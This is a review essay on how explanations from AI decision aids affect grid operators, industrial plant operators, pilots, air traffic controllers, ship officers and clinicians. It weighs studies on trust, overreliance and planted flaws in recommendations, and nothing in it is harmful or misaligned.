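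Miller recommends the approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Operators have that time when planning tomorrow's switching, but hardly when they have 15 minutes to resolve an overload. Koster saw TenneT operators under pressure narrow their attention to the immediate problem, sometimes to a single chart of line loadings, and explore again only when things were calm. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is likely to take more effort than reading a recommendation.

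Experiments give the idea some support. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, but they also under-relied on it slightly more.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, got a less favorable result on accuracy. They asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. But recommendations made people more willing to accept a theme on weak evidence, and the estimated effect was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.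 People who saw only the evidence applied about the same standard as people who had no AI help.

If grid operators react the same way, a well-explained recommendation could lead them to accept an unsafe plan that they would have questioned on their own. Grid operation is very different from word puzzles, and Miller was involved in both experiments, so an independent test with operators would be very useful.

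GridOptions also follows only part of Miller's idea. Prudence would comment on the operator's own plan, whereas the first version of GridOptions mostly compares plans from its own list. Its developers list interactive calculations as a later extension that would let operators explore other actions on the same screen. For now, operators can test their own ideas in the control room's separate simulation software.

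### What the evaluation measured

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in its evaluation. In the first round, each filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Only three took part in the second round, which produced the recordings and the scores for workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them for doing very well on the first tasks and the third for doing less well.

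| Measure | Score, 0 to 100 | Operators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Completing each small task, with or without help |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Answers to a standard questionnaire of ten statements |
| Workload | 0 | 3 | Self-rated demands, effort and frustration; lower is better |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Familiarity with AI aids, confidence in them and acceptance for daily use |
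| Match with the design | 100 | 3 | Whether operators used the tool in the way its designers expected |
| Consistency | 99.3 | 3 | How similar the operators' steps were |

Four operators completed every task without trouble, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The trust score was lower than the other scores because the operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, although they thought AI could help with their work.

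These excellent scores suggest that operators find the screen easy to use, but they are much weaker evidence about the quality of operators' decisions. The task-success score measures whether an operator could find the right table or button, not whether the resulting plan was good. The workload score comes from three people trying out a tool they already knew, with no emergency to deal with. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether operators plan better with GridOptions than without it.

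The most serious limit is that the tool never gave a poor solution in the test cases, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't show whether operators would catch one. Even the near-perfect consistency is hard to interpret, because an operator who merely clicked through the tables could leave much the same record as one who studied every line loading.

A solution could be poor even though a trusted simulator calculates its figures, for example because the forecast was wrong. Koster watched an operator deal with a line whose loading rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no such problem. The operator devised and simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough. If anyone had planned that day with GridOptions, every loading on the screen would have contained the same error. The forecasts also came only every one to three hours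 and did not include the causes of the congestion they predicted, so operators worked these out from weather, prices and maintenance schedules.

The best plan might also be missing from the list. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studied one very congested day on TenneT's grid. It calculated all 83 of the best trade-offs between line loading, switching and two measures of how far the grid departs from its normal arrangement. In each, no goal could improve without another getting worse. The paper also tested an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising plans. The best version of the search found nine of the 83 and missed every plan that kept all lines within their limits, including one that needed only a single change of arrangement during the day.

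Groeneveld and colleagues did not test GridOptions, which searches in a different way. But GridOptions also samples and filters, so it too could leave out a better plan, and operators could not detect the omission by checking the figures on the screen. The exact method avoids this problem when there are few enough options to search completely. It took less than three minutes once the line loadings were ready, though those loadings came from an approximation that ignores voltage problems. Where a complete search is impossible, the screen should at least show a warning that better plans may exist.

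### A recommendation on its own

ACAT, a prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, takes the more traditional approach. It recommends actions for contingency analysis, the routine in which operators work out what would happen if a particular component failed and how to prepare for it. It uses a neural network trained on simulated failures and displays the recommended sequence of actions as text.

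In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT in a replica control room with one participant, a research engineer who had worked for several power utilities. He solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, and never saw the same one twice in a day.

Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* that ACAT made no clear difference to the participant's performance. He was slightly faster without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. He generally trusted it less than the operations manual and often ignored it. His heartbeat suggested that he was working a little harder early in the trials with ACAT. These results were partly due to the tool identifying places on the grid by number, whereas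 operators use substation names, and giving advice that departed from normal practice.

The manual shows what a better explanation might contain. In one example from Wenskovitch and colleagues, losing a line would drop the voltage in one area to 80% of normal. The operator first checks whether any nearby equipment could raise the voltage, and finds none. The nearest generator is off but available, so the operator asks for it to start. Even with it running, the voltage would be too low, and there are no other generators, so the operator has to cut off some customers. A decision aid could present its advice in the same order, with an answer at each step that the operator could check against the grid.

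However, people may not check advice even when they can. The engineer could have tried ACAT's suggestions in a simulator but often set them aside anyway. The study had only one participant and used an early prototype, so it can reveal flaws in the design but not how operators in general respond to a bare recommendation.

### Alarms and forecasts in industrial plants

Operators in power stations and factories also need to know why a model has raised an alarm or predicted a problem. Two studies from the European project EXPLAIN reached quite different conclusions about feature attribution.

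Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, built a dashboard for the Boxberg coal power plant in Germany. Its model learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation and flags a situation when its reproduction is poor. Five operators, from trainees to veterans of 40 years, saw a demonstration and then rated four forms of explanation in interviews of about 15 minutes:

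- **Sensor contributions**, a form of feature attribution, got the highest rating from all five. It told them where to send a colleague to look for the fault.
- **Actual and expected trends** for a chosen sensor also did very well. Operators could already make this comparison, but only by digging through several screens.
- **Related alarms** surprised the developers, who had doubted that operators would want to see alarms they already had. Operators liked having the relevant ones in one place.
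- **Similar past situations** were useful mainly when someone had already found out what caused them.

The dashboard has a fifth form, a short text summary, but the developers added it after the interviews, so the operators never rated it.

The chart of sensor contributions comes directly from the model's errors on each sensor, so it fairly represents what drove the alarm. It may not identify the broken part, because a fault in one machine can disturb readings further down the line. The chart may still be good enough for a control room deciding where to look first. But Dix and colleagues collected opinions about a demonstration and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault faster or recognize a false alarm.

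Feature attribution caused more confusion in a copper mine and a paper mill. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting dashboard with eight operators at the mine and six at the mill. The dashboard predicted copper recovery or wood pulp quality and showed how important each sensor was to the forecast.

Most operators did not understand the display at first glance, though it led them to look at the important sensors first. Those who knew less about AI often took an important sensor to be a cause of the predicted change. At the mill, this left them puzzled about why the current pulp quality was important for predicting pulp quality. Most also thought the model adjusted important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the process directly. Some wrongly thought the bands showing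 the accuracy of past forecasts were the limits within which they should keep the process.

Acting on an important variable as if it were a cause could be dangerous. If a chemical's flow rate is important to a forecast, changing the flow won't necessarily change the outcome, because the forecast may rely only on a correlation between the two. An operator who wants to know what to change needs a simulation or a causal model of the process.

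Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough and recommend letting operators compare sensors as they do in their usual systems, which seems sensible. But they also suggest that explanations can build trust by featuring variables that operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". Such an explanation would be plausible but not faithful to the model. Showing those variables in a separate panel, labeled as information about the process, would be safer.

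The operators' different goals help reconcile the two studies. Operators in Boxberg wanted to know where to look, and a ranked list of sensors suits that purpose. Those in the mine and the mill wanted to know why a value would rise or fall, and they read a ranking as a list of causes. Neither study tested an AI's recommendation to act.

### New platforms and language-model assistants

More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control that also funded the GridOptions evaluation. By September 2025 it had produced a test protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report published on the European Commission's CORDIS site. The protocol covers workload, trust and usability. The report describes methods and prototypes but gives no results from trials with operators.

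In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026) presented AINETUS, a platform that connects an operator's screen to a grid simulator and to AI agents that learn by trial and error. LF Energy, an open-source software organization, says the platform will give control rooms explainable recommendations for managing congestion, though for now this is what the developers intend.

Software companies are promoting language-model assistants for the same control rooms. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 industry panel, Khuhro argues that operators face more data, more scenarios and faster change. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which has its own operator assistant to promote. Operators do face these pressures, but that doesn't show that a text rationale improves switching decisions.

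The text summary added at Boxberg fills in a template by fixed rules, so an anomaly score above a certain threshold becomes "very high". The wording may be crude, but the template has a modest advantage over a language model because it can't invent a cause, which an operator in a hurry might not notice. If a control room does use a language model, it should show the model's text beside the simulator's own figures so that the operator can compare them.

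### Which form to choose

When an operator has time to choose between actions, the best-supported form of explanation is a small set of plans with the simulated consequences of each, because the operator can check them. Feature attribution is better suited to finding the source of an alarm, preferably with the attributions shown next to the actual and expected readings.

The case for showing consequences rests more on this reasoning than on results. The evaluations of GridOptions, ACAT and the two plant dashboards involved a total of 27 operators and one research engineer. None compared how well people decided with different forms of explanation or reported whether operators caught advice that the researchers knew to be bad.

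TenneT could start to fill that gap in a training session. It could show its eight senior operators a GridOptions screen that uses an outdated forecast or omits the best plan, and count how many notice.

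## Explaining a recommendation or an automatic action to pilots and air traffic controllers

Zhang and colleagues ran a test like this with 32 airline pilots, who faced three emergencies in a simulator. One recommendation looked sound but ignored an important fact. The pilots had minutes to choose an airport, and in one case much longer. Other aviation systems leave far less time. An F-16 fighter about to hit the ground, for example, pulls up by itself before its pilot could read an explanation.

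### A recommendation with a planted flaw

Each pilot worked through all three emergencies with one of four versions of a tablet app. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with details such as the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. The first had only these. The second also recommended up to three airports once the pilot had entered the type of emergency, and colored a table cell yellow if the airport barely met a criterion or red if it failed one. The third gave no recommendations but showed the colored cells as hints, starting in normal flight. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

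The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that added up a weighted score for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues argue that having so many criteria makes it about as opaque as a neural network. The colored cells correctly showed which criteria an airport failed, but not how much each criterion counted toward the total score.

The app's flawed recommendation came in the third emergency, when a power cut closed Hamburg airport. It recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg, but it did not account for traffic. Every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover had filled up in the real incident behind the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the app considered only what was in the table, and four other pilots had raised the traffic problem unprompted in an earlier discussion. Any pilot who brought up traffic during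 the experiment learned that Hanover was running out of room, so those who still chose Hanover had not considered traffic.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover | Considered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The rise from one pilot to six is large, but the groups were very small. Recommendations made the error six times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely. A one-sided test gave a probability of 0.02 that chance would produce so large a rise. Correcting for the three comparisons with the table-only group would raise that to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The smaller increases in the other two groups could easily be due to chance.

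The last column weakens the result further. Two pilots who had only the table avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, without thinking of traffic. Five pilots considered traffic with only the table and two did with the recommendations, a difference that could also be chance. Any repeat of the experiment should record why people avoid a bad option as well as whether they do.

The other two emergencies provide little evidence about overreliance. After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the airport the app recommended. For the passenger with a suspected heart attack, the app recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this choice, but 31 made it, including seven of the eight without AI. The Hamburg case always came last, so pilots saw the flawed advice after the app had seemed right twice. That order is realistic for a good tool, and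 it may have made them less careful.

### How accurate hints misled pilots

Half of the pilots who saw only hints also chose Hanover. The app had marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who didn't see the colors either said the wet runways didn't matter or didn't mention them. Many who saw the colors also thought the wet runways were harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

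These hints correctly described the app's criteria, and pilots could check them against the weather reports. But the hints may still have steered pilots toward the wrong airport by making a trivial drawback look serious. A faithful, checkable explanation can still mislead through emphasis, so designers should ask operators how serious each warning is before choosing its color.

The experiment can't isolate how explanations affected the pilots who saw recommendations, because the recommendations always came with colored cells. A fifth group that saw recommendations without colors would have helped.

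The pilots thought aloud, which gives some idea of how the recommendations affected them. In the heart attack case, pilots who had only recommendations tended to start with the first airport on the list and look for objections, which Zhang and colleagues call backward reasoning. Pilots who had seen hints in normal flight had often already decided where they would go in an emergency. Six of the eight who then got recommendations used them to confirm their own plan. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

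After the engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with only the table. When Hamburg closed and nobody was in a hurry, the AI made no clear difference to how quickly pilots decided. Pilots given only recommendations were never clearly faster than those given hints, apparently because they spent the time they saved checking the recommendations.

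Preparing in normal flight didn't always help. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had flown further and the pilots' understanding of the situation was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, not for a closed destination.

Some pilots edited the criteria when the app did not recommend the airport they preferred. If the app then recommended it, they took this as confirmation. One pilot could not get the app to recommend his airport, and he reconsidered his choice. A recommendation that a pilot gets by changing the criteria is not a second opinion, so an app that allows such changes should keep its original ranking visible.

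In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of the information, which the version without AI also provided. Only three wondered why the app recommended a particular airport, while seventeen asked what it took into account. For example, they asked whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. A clear label would answer those questions without any research into the model.

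Every pilot accepted the hints, while 11 rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful. But the Hanover result is a reason not to treat acceptance as evidence of safety. Several pilots proposed showing a recommendation only after the pilot has decided. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet until the first officer has given an opinion, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. The experiment did not test that idea. It also put one pilot in a cockpit that normally has two, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover or agreed with what the screen showed.

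### Newer assistants for choosing an airport

*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* (Niermann, Küls and colleagues) describes a tablet app from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that also runs throughout the flight. It evaluates 16 categories of information and always shows the three airports it rates highest. Earlier DLR research found that crews can take up to 20 minutes to choose an airport. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 280 kilometers in that time, so an airport that was within reach at the start may be out of reach by the end.

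The crew selects one of four modes: general awareness, medical, technical, or land as soon as possible. Each mode weights the factors differently. The medical mode, for instance, considers the travel time from the airport to a hospital.

A ring around each airport on the map fills as the airport's rating rises, so the crew can see whether the first choice is far ahead or nearly tied with the second. A comparison view grays out whatever the three airports have in common. Pilots can also replace the third airport with one they choose and see how it compares, which gives them a contrastive explanation about an alternative they are actually considering. They can try this out in normal flight.

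The DLR app considers how busy an airport is, so it might have caught the problem at Hanover. But it will leave out other factors. Niermann and colleagues still plan to add the political situation, which could make it difficult for passengers to travel on.

Niermann and colleagues expect trust to grow when the app's suggestions match what the crew had in mind. The app favors airports ahead of the aircraft, which makes sense because the aircraft keeps flying while the crew decides. But they note that people favor options ahead of them even when the best one is behind, and that crews accept an airport ahead more readily than one behind. If developers tune an assistant to match pilots' expectations, it will be least useful when those expectations are wrong.

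The paper says the assistant significantly reduced pilots' mental load but gives no measurements. Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the interface in workshops, but the paper doesn't report any test using bad advice. An earlier assistant, which used deep learning to calculate new routes, got as far as a simulator. *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight professional pilots liked the concept, but that the interface needed more work before it could reduce their workload.

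### Rules a pilot could read

Pilots might not need a separate explanation if the model is interpretable. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared two interpretable models with a neural network. The data came from a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 emergencies. The survey described each airport by seven factors, including crosswind, remaining fuel and spare runway length, so the models received 21 numbers for each emergency and had to pick the preferred airport.

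Both interpretable models were learning classifier systems, which evolve a collection of IF–THEN rules and favor those that predict well. In the simpler one, a rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and applies when every input is within its limits. An invented example is: "If airport A has 800 to 1,500 meters of spare runway and a crosswind of 0 to 12 knots, choose A."

The other model replaces these limits with an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted sphere in 21 dimensions. A rule applies when (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*A*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) ≤ 1, where *μ* is the center of the ellipsoid and the matrix *A* sets its shape and tilt. Such a rule can express a trade-off, such as tolerating more crosswind when the runway is longer. But a full matrix for 21 inputs contains 231 separate numbers, and the center adds 21 more.

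| Model | Accuracy | Could a pilot read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with ellipsoids | 86.3% | Hardly |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No |
| Rules with upper and lower limits | 78.3% | Yes, one rule at a time |

The readable rules were the least accurate. Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoids offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but also call them difficult to interpret. The researchers showed neither kind of rule to pilots.

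The accuracy figures should also be read with caution. Twelve emergencies are too few to train a model, so the researchers combined the 36 airports into all 7,140 possible sets of three. A formula then labeled each new set by its similarity to the original 12. The models were therefore mostly learning to match the formula, and the same airports appeared in both the training and the test data. Even a model that imitated pilots perfectly would copy any mistake most of them make.

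### When the aircraft acts first

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Its main purpose is to save pilots who are disoriented or unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the system rescued a trainee who had passed out under high acceleration. The trainee could not have used even a short explanation. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

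Pilots can switch off the Air Force's automatic collision avoidance system, so it protects them only if they are willing to leave it on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about what had earned their trust. The most important factor was that the system did not take over when it wasn't needed. The designers' first rule was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and only their third was to avoid a collision, the system's main purpose.

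Test pilots flew toward the ground, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety so that researchers could find out when an automatic pull-up would stop being a nuisance. The researchers use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between that limit and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Earlier projects had used height above the ground instead of time. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that the resulting system acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid impact. The pilots said it never acted sooner than they would have.

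The test pilots also trusted Auto GCAS because it had proved reliable in tests and used the pull-up they had learned in training. None of this required an explanation in flight. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the timing of the pull-up, and instructors can teach this in advance. It would be much harder to prepare pilots for an opaque neural network that took control for varying reasons.

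The system's one display cue is a pair of arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display that move toward each other as the danger grows, so the pilot can anticipate when the system will act. They show what the system is about to do, but not why. The test pilots found the cue useful, but Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use it to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and also concluded that the cue could change how they fly. Researchers could settle whether it does by using flight recordings to compare how much margin pilots leave with and without the cue.

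The 15 test pilots were not typical users. They had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years, and most strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers. Some thought so highly of the team that they had more trust in the system even before flying it. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) also attribute part of the system's success to the close fit between the engineers' and test pilots' cultures. An airline pilot who receives a tool from an unfamiliar supplier has no such relationship with its engineers.

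Ho and colleagues found that operational pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Their trust developed through healthy skepticism, news that the system had saved lives, and a tendency to blame faults on hardware. This tendency to blame hardware shows why an explanation after the event has to be faithful to what the system did. A hardware fault may affect one aircraft, but a software fault could affect every F-16 with the same program. Investigators need a record of what the system sensed and what triggered it, rather than a plausible story about a bad sensor.

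### A map of safe routes for controllers

Air traffic controllers usually have longer than 1.5 seconds, but their aircraft keep moving while they read. Hurter, Degas and colleagues gave 21 experienced and student controllers a tool for resolving conflicts, where aircraft are on course to pass too close together. They compared three displays with different levels of explanation and concluded that explanations were not always necessary. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two of these displays in more detail. The research teams overlap and the 21 participants appear to be the same, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence.

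The tool used a genetic algorithm that scored many sets of possible routes by the length of any conflict, the distance flown and the number of turns. The plain display showed the chosen solution, the instructions to give each aircraft and how close the aircraft would come to each other.

The second display added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked course changes that would keep the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that would not. Unlike a feature-attribution heat map, this one let users check alternatives, such as whether an aircraft could turn left when the AI had suggested right.

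The map came directly from the algorithm's search, so it showed something of how the tool reached its answer, but reading it required care. Where green and red overlapped, an aircraft could pass safely only if another one also changed course. An uncolored area might be safe airspace that the search had barely explored.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the heat map |
|---|---|
| Mental workload, from brain activity | Lower (*p* = 0.034) |
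| Willingness to use the tool, from a questionnaire | Higher (*p* = 0.048) |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Higher, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.070) |
| Expected benefit to their own work | No clear difference (*p* = 0.620) |
| Whether they caught bad advice | Not measured |

The interviews were less favorable. The experienced controllers preferred the plain solution and worried that the map could clutter the display and hide critical information. Students liked the map's clarity. Participants thought the map would be more useful for training and planning than for live control.

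The lower workload is hard to interpret. It could mean that the map made the solution easier to understand, or that people checked the solution less because it looked convincing. The researchers estimated workload by comparing slow brain waves at the front of the head, which tend to strengthen with mental effort, with a rhythm farther back that tends to weaken. Each participant provided data from only one scenario per display, after a warm-up. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such maps could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they did not measure either errors or decision times.

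According to one comment from the interviews, some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the AI proposed a different one. This doubt can help a student catch a mistake, but it is dangerous if it leads them to accept a wrong proposal. Researchers should test this effect by planting errors in the AI's proposals.

### Contrastive explanations at sea

Like an air traffic controller, an officer supervising a self-steering ship must judge a proposed change of course before it is too late. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) developed contrastive explanations for this purpose in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. Their system adds up seven penalties for each possible maneuver, including those for collision risk, breaking the rules for ships, and departing from the planned course and speed. It proposes the maneuver with the lowest total.

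The explanation compares this proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as turning the other way. For each comparison it gives a single reason, the cost on which the proposal has the biggest advantage. If *τ\** is the proposal, *τ′* the alternative and *f* one of the costs, the program picks the *f* for which *f*(*τ\**) − *f*(*τ′*) is most negative. A simplified example with invented costs shows how this works when two ships meet head-on:

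| Cost | Proposed turn to the right | Alternative turn to the left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Breach of the rules | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Departure from planned course | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | −6 |

The program would tell the officer only that the right turn follows the rules. This explanation would accurately reflect the system's calculation, but the officer would not learn that the left turn stays closer to the planned course, because the method leaves out every criterion on which the alternative does better. Miller's objection that contrastive explanations give reasons only for the AI's choice therefore applies even when the explanation is faithful. A simple improvement would be to show the largest disadvantage of the AI's choice next to its largest advantage.

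Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the proposed maneuver in each. They rated the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision. In the simplest encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanations because the planned route on the map was clear enough. Another thought they could help in complex situations with several ships. The ratings also suggested that reading the explanations added to the officers' workload.

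All four officers accepted both maneuvers that involved one other ship. In the third encounter, with two ships approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a different maneuver that would break a rule. The system could not communicate with other ships, so its explanation could not address their main concern. The fourth officer said that seeing the alternative had helped in deciding to accept.

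The study can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's judgment, since every officer saw them and none of the maneuvers was deliberately wrong. The officers could also pause and rewind the video. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves, as pilots can with the DLR app. That would make the comparison more relevant but would take time.

### Whether there is time to use an explanation

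The time an operator has to read an explanation, check it and act varies even within one profession. Cartocci and colleagues point out that controllers in an airport tower need very short, directly usable information, while those handling aircraft at cruising altitude can explore a display like the heat map.

| Time available | Example | What the operator can use at that moment | What has to happen at another time |
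|---|---|---|---|
| Several minutes or more | Choosing another airport | A comparison of options, including the operator's own | Practice with the display in normal flight |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Judging a proposed turn | The planned route and its main consequence, with more detail on request | Learning what the system leaves out; reviewing disagreements afterward |
| Under two seconds | Automatic pull-up | At most, a familiar cue that the machine is about to act | Training and demonstrations before; a faithful record after |

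The boundaries are approximate, so designers should use a simulator to measure how long operators take to check an explanation, including when the explanation is wrong. If checking takes longer than the real situation allows, the explanation belongs in training or the debriefing, and the live display should show only what the machine is about to do.

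## Explaining a diagnosis to a clinician

A doctor diagnosing from a scan or photograph usually has more time to read an explanation than an air traffic controller watching two aircraft converge, and can judge the AI's reasons against years of training. If explanations help professionals catch an AI's mistakes in any field, they should help in this one.

Three randomized vignette trials, with 711 clinicians in total, have studied AI explanations of diagnoses. The largest found that heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The results of the other two, both published in 2026, seem to conflict on whether a text rationale helps, mostly because the trials compared different things.

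### A biased model and its heat maps

In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD explained a patient's breathing failure. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who took part in 2022 and early 2023. For each patient, they read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at the chest X-ray. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

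The clinicians then judged six more patients using an AI's ratings of the three diagnoses. For three patients, the ratings came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that each rating was based on.

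| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from no AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were on their own.

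The heat maps contained a clue to the flaw. For patients over 80, they highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and is not a sign of pneumonia. To use the clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone and not lung, work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and then discount the rating. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A plain sentence saying that the rating depended on signs of the patient's age would have saved some of that work, though the trial didn't test one. Someone would also have to discover the bias before writing such a sentence, and it would then be better to fix the model.

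On average, without heat maps, one biased rating lowered accuracy about as much as four good ones raised it. A bias that affected one patient in five would cancel the tool's whole gain in accuracy. A hospital would probably benefit more from testing the model on patients of different ages and sexes before installing it than from adding a heat map afterward.

Heat maps may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the more reliable studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

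### Four kinds of support for a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps with other forms of explanation. The clinicians in the study were 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

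Each physician saw photographs of 12 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, in order. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four versions:

- **Prediction alone**, with a confidence score.
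- **A heat map** laid over the photograph.
- **Similar cases**, in the form of three other photographs.
- **A text rationale**, in short bullet points.

The similar cases all had the predicted diagnosis, so none could serve as evidence against it. The text rationale was just as one-sided. GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images, wrote it after being told what another model had predicted. It was instructed to give reasons for that diagnosis, to list only those it was certain of and to add nothing else. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's workings, so its text could match how that model reached its prediction only by coincidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also have made the text sound more confident.

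Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. Every version of the AI made them much more accurate.

| Form of support | Gain in first diagnosis, in points | Gain in any of three diagnoses, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar cases | 21.0 | 43.8 |
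| Text rationale | 17.7 | 36.9 |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the average for first diagnoses, but much too strong as a conclusion. The average was 8.1 points lower with the text rationale than with the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The preprint gives a *p* value of 0.268 in its main text and 0.205 in an appendix, neither close to significance. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the published version, also reports that the researchers do not consider the difference significant. If any of the three diagnoses counts, the heat map had the highest average.

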